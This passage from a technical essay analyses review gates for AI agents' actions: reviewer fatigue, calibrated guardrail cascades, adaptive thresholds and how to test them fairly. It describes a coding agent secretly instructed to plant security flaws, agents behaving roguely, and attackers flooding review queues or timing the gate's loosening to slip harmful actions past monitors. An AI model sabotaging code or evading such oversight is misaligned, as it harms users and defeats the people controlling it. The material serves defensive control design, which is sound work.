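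Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between each person's early and late reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' first and last tenths of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which looks more like habit. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals.

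The company's reviewers should see which files an action would change, as well as the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not told them what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

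### How accurate the reviewers must be

So far, the company has mostly assumed that its reviewers catch every harmful action. If they catch only a share d, escalating an action that has probability p of being harmful costs 1 + 100(1 − d)p. The company can compare this with the cost of allowing or blocking the action to find how accurate its reviewers have to be.

| Raw score | Corrected probability | Best decision without review | Share reviewers must catch |
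|---|---:|---|---:|
| 0.002 to 0.01 | 0.015 | Allow | 67% |
| 0.01 to 0.8 | 0.025 | Allow | 40% |
| Above 0.8 | 0.6 | Block | 98.3% |

The last row shows that, surprisingly, correcting the scores can leave the company worse off. After the correction, the company sent the 100 top-scoring actions to reviewers instead of blocking them, because 40 were harmless. But the other 60 were harmful, and if reviewers approve more than one of those by mistake, the company loses more than it gains from allowing the harmless ones.

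If the reviewers catch half of all harmful actions, the company should allow actions that score between 0.002 and 0.01, review those between 0.01 and 0.8, and block the rest. Its gate made the same decisions before the correction. These decisions would cost 13,725 a day, compared with 17,375 if the company followed the corrected scores and ignored its reviewers' mistakes.

The company should therefore measure its reviewers as well as its monitor. It can mix test actions it knows are harmful into the queue, without ever running them, much as Anthropic swapped the text of a prompt in its experiment. If reviewers catch 90 of 100, the 95% interval for their true catch rate is 83% to 94%. That is good enough for the two middle ranges but not for the top one, which the gate should keep blocking.

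The reviewer's accuracy also depends on how much the gate escalates. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer could do 25 reviews without mistakes, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the gate escalated 64% of all actions. At that rate, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when the gate escalated everything.

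Turan points out that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it isn't evidence about real people. But it does show how much staffing could matter. If the company's reviewers followed the same curve but stayed reliable for 50 reviews, they would catch about 55% of the harmful actions when checking 160 actions in a shift, and about 88% when checking 80. Reviewing the 3,000 actions with a probability of 0.015 would be a waste of money at the heavier load but worthwhile at the lighter one, provided that reviewers could do other work for the rest of the shift.

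### Guardrail cascades

A stronger monitor can do some of this work instead of people. In a guardrail cascade, a cheap monitor checks every item and passes only the uncertain ones to a larger model. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tested cascades that correct the scores before deciding what to pass on. Standard methods such as Platt scaling reduced the ECE below 2.5% in most cases. A cascade of a 2-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model was then within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy, at 55% lower cost.

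This is decent evidence that calibrated scores help a builder save money. It is weaker evidence about rare harms, because one percentage point of accuracy is five times the company's base rate. A cascade also can't correct the first monitor's confident misses, because those actions never reach the second monitor. At the company, the 47.5 harmful actions in the lowest range would be missed this way.

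*Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (2026) describes a cascade that responds to poor calibration automatically. It filters database rows using two thresholds, like the company's gate. After each batch, it refits the score correction and both thresholds using new labels. Rows from badly calibrated score ranges get more widely spread corrected scores, so more of them tend to fall between the thresholds and go to the stronger model. The labels take effect after a one-batch delay, so if the company did this daily, Tuesday's labels would first affect Thursday's decisions.

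The savings depend on how many items the cheap monitor passes on. *CT0* (2026) describes a security model that can either answer at once or write out a longer answer. If the quick answer costs c₁ and the long one c₂, the cascade is cheaper than always writing the long answer as long as it escalates fewer than

$$1 - \frac{c_1}{c_2}$$

of the cases. If the quick answer costs a tenth as much, for example, the limit is 90%. But when one of the two ways of answering was clearly better, the cascade did worse than using that one alone. The loss was 2.0 points on reviewing agents' risky actions and 14.2 on detecting refusals, where the quick answer was already nearly perfect.

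Passing more cases to the next stage of a cascade doesn't always improve accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades for finding false statements in language models' answers. Accuracy on three types of error peaked when the first model passed 20% to 30% of the items to the next stage. For another type, passing any items to the next stage made the results worse.

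A cascade also takes on the mistakes of its last stage. *False Floors* (2026) tested systems that send risky requests from a cheap model to a fixed fallback model. Escalation reduced the rate of harm from 5.9% to 0.3% for one cheap model. The other twelve caused no harm on their own, but escalation raised their rate to 0.3%, the fallback model's own rate.

Finally, a builder can't rely on the number of escalations to reveal a rise in harm. *StepShield* (2026) describes a cascade that monitors agents for rogue behaviour. Fixed text patterns settled 74.2% of the agents' steps, and a language model judged the rest. When the rate of rogue behaviour rose from 1% to 20%, the share passed to the language model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. Such a small increase keeps the cost predictable, but the builder would need audits to notice the change in behaviour.

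### When the review queue is full

Suppose the company's reviewers can check 4,500 actions a day and the gate escalates 5,000. The queue then grows by 500 a day, and after ten days it holds more than a full day's work. Making agents wait is therefore a good way to handle a temporary surge in escalations, but not a permanent shortage of reviewers.

Blocking or allowing all the overflow leads to large losses. If nobody could review any of the 5,000 actions, the loss would be about 24,200 a day from blocking them all and 15,250 from allowing them all. Allowing the overflow loses less, but it lets an attacker get a harmful action approved by filling the queue. The gate should block the overflow from the top range, where the loss from blocking is only 2 per action, and hold the rest until a person or a stronger monitor can check it.

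The company could also limit what its agents can do. Suppose it takes frequent backups and cuts off outside network access, so that a typical harmful action causes 10 units of harm instead of 100. The allow threshold then rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and the gate can allow the two middle ranges, leaving only the 100 top-scoring actions outside the allow region. Adjusting the thresholds alone could not save as much reviewing without increasing the harm. Anthropic describes such sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. An agent that has to publish code or change a live database also can't do all its work inside one.

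### Keeping automatic caution stable

Suppose the company recalculated the margin for its lowest range every day from that day's 400 audits. If all 400 actions are harmless, the upper end of the interval is 0.0095, just below the cut-off, so the gate allows the range. If one is harmful, the upper end is 0.014 and the gate escalates all 95,000 actions. At the true harm rate of 0.05%, this would happen on about 18% of days even if nothing had changed. The company would review an average of about 22,000 actions a day, more than four times as many as it needs to.

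A rule that could only tighten would be worse. It would close the range after five or six days on average, with about a 0.25% chance that the range would still be open after a month. People can create the same problem without a formula by tightening the gate after every incident and never checking whether it still needs to be so strict.

Averaging over a longer period reduces the noise. If the company pooled its last ten days of audits, it would expect two harmful actions among 4,000 and would close the range only if it found 28. But if the rate of harm suddenly rose to 1%, the audits would take about a week to find 28.

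The company therefore needs a faster rule for tightening. It can treat two harmful actions among one day's 400 audits as an alarm, since this rarely happens by chance. After an alarm, the company labels 1,000 more actions from the range and closes it only if at least four are harmful. If the rate is still 0.05%, the chance of closing the range by mistake is about 0.2%. If the rate has risen to 1%, the chance of leaving it open is about 1%. A false alarm then requires 1,000 reviews instead of 95,000. For harms much worse than 100, the company should close the range first and label the actions afterwards.

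Loosening the gate should take stronger evidence than tightening it. The company could wait to reopen the range until the upper end of the interval is below 0.005, half the level at which it closes, so that a rate near the cut-off doesn't make the gate switch back and forth. The evidence should come from a random sample that reviewers have time to investigate, because people with nine seconds per action will mark almost everything harmless. A person should also approve the change, because an attacker who knows that the gate loosens after a quiet period can wait for one. That person may notice that the quiet period followed a logging failure or a change in what people report.

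A rule that automatically escalates more actions when harm rises can also create a feedback loop. More escalations make reviewers less accurate, so more harmful actions get through, and the rule escalates even more. The company can prevent this by letting the rule at most double the number of reviews. A manager should have to approve any larger increase, and agents can work with fewer permissions until the manager decides.

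Attackers can flood the gate with harmless actions. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among them. When the gate escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the gate escalated 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, it succeeded roughly 80% of the time at either escalation rate.

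Less escalation therefore delays this attack but doesn't prevent it. A limit on each session is more effective. For example, the company could suspend a session after 50 reviews until someone has examined the whole session, and it could set a similar limit for each user. Claude Code has a similar limit of three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, but it then returns to manual approval instead of stopping. That may be a weak response because Anthropic's testers refused so few dangerous commands, although people who have just seen several blocks may be more alert.

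If anyone can make the gate stricter by reporting harm, a few people can also halt the company's agents by filing enough false reports. The company should count only reports that a reviewer has confirmed, and if it can't check them all, it should check them in random order.

Alarms based on changes in the traffic need similar care. Leong found that one common type raised 5.4 times as many false alarms as intended on mixed traffic, unless the builder set its threshold using mixed traffic. An overall alarm can also miss a change in one kind of harm. In *DriftGuard* (2026), which monitored toxic comments, the overall measure of change was 0.0775, far below its alarm level of 0.30, even though the rate of attacks on people's identity had risen by 3.25 percentage points, more than six times the alarm level for such attacks.

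### A fair test against a fixed threshold

A gate that escalates more actions will usually allow less harm, whatever made it escalate them. Suppose an automatic rule responds to the company's calibration error by raising escalations from 1,900 to 4,900 a day, and the number of harmful actions allowed falls from 92.5 to 47.5. The rule would have reduced harm, but no more than a fixed cut-off of 0.002 set in advance, which would escalate the same 4,900 actions and allow the same 47.5 harmful ones.

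The decisive test is to compare the adaptive rule with a fixed threshold that escalates the same number of actions. Both should use the same monitor, initial labels and reviewers. The adaptive rule's audits also take reviewers' time, so the fixed threshold should get that time as extra reviews. The builder can match the totals by setting the fixed threshold after the test, but this gives it the benefit of hindsight, so a second fixed threshold, chosen beforehand from the expected workload, is worth including too. The daily maximum number of reviews should also be the same, because otherwise the adaptive rule could do well by requiring 50,000 reviews on one bad day.

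The test also needs harms that neither gate has seen. The company could leave every action that handles passwords out of its labels, then introduce such actions during the test. It should stage several changes:

- five times as many harmful actions of the familiar kinds
- a common new command that is harmless but gets high scores
- a new AI agent
- a server whose contents have become sensitive, so that old commands now do harm
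- an attacker who repeats an action that the monitor scores near zero

The tests include a new harmless command because a rule that tightens after every change would appear to work in the other cases. A period without any change would show how often the rule tightens for no reason.

The main results should be the loss from the harm allowed, the amount of harmless work stopped or delayed, and the recovery time. Recovery time could be the number of days until the gate's daily loss is within 10% of that of the best fixed gate for the new traffic. The builder should measure it again after the change ends, because the gate must also relax to count as recovered.

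Small differences take a lot of data to detect. If the two gates handled separate but similar traffic, the fixed one would have to allow about 1,500 harmful actions before the company could expect to detect a 10% improvement. At 47.5 a day, that would take about a month. In practice, the company would plant harmful actions in a copy of its systems, where it knows which actions are harmful and none can do real damage.

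The test should include the reviewers, because results for a single component can look better than results for the whole system. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, studied an assistant that uses a gate to decide when to offer a hint during a conversation, then writes the hint. It wrote exactly the right hint 29.7% of the time when a perfect gate chose the moments, but 26.2% with a real gate.

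### What published studies have compared

No published study appears to have run this whole test. Overman and Bayati ran a test similar to one part of it. They had a coding agent write patches for real software problems and secretly told it to plant a security flaw in some of them. The share of problems with this instruction rose from 20% to 80% after the first 100 problems and fell back after the next 100. With a target of 5%, their rule accepted flawed patches for 6.1% of the problems during the middle period. A rival rule, which adjusted a voting threshold to reach the same target, accepted them for 18.2%.

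Both rules were adaptive, though, and they were matched on their target rather than on their number of overrides. The rule could also stop a lot of harmless work. In an earlier version of the experiment, the agent was told to plant a flaw in about 30% of the problems. With a 5% target, the rule fell back on its default for 66% of all problems, so it must have overridden the agent on many where nothing was wrong. Overman and Bayati also compared their rule with an older method that keeps its caution fixed, but in a simple grid world.

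*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) compared an adaptive threshold with a fixed one on questions with ten possible answers. When philosophy questions became much more common, the fixed method left the right answer out of its set 48.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for the adaptive one. But the adaptive sets contained 8.9 of the ten answers on average, and the fixed ones only 5.7. A fixed threshold that kept 8.9 answers on average might have done nearly as well. The adaptive method's error rate also barely changed when the questions did, so someone who watched only that rate would have missed the change. The company should therefore track how much its gate escalates alongside how much harm it allows.

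Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026), in *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, set out to compare adaptive thresholds with fixed ones in a system that screens requests to a language model. Their adaptive thresholds depend on the subject and on how far the system trusts the user, not on a measured error, so the results can't settle whether calibration error is a good guide to caution.

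The test could compare monitors at the same rate of false alarms, so that no monitor looks better just by flagging more. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) used this method. A monitor that read a model's internal state before the model answered caught 22.5% of the harmful cases, about ten percentage points less than the model's own refusals caught.

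*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a good way to count needless stops. It uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that an agent should act on one and hold back on the other. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always refusing scores zero. The best of 17 models got 59.5% of the pairs right. The company could build similar pairs from its own traffic, such as two identical delete commands where only one folder has a backup.

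Even simpler combinations are rare. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, reviewed 17 evaluations of models that return probabilities for automated decisions. None measured both a threshold's error rate on held-out data and how well the system rejects requests outside its scope.
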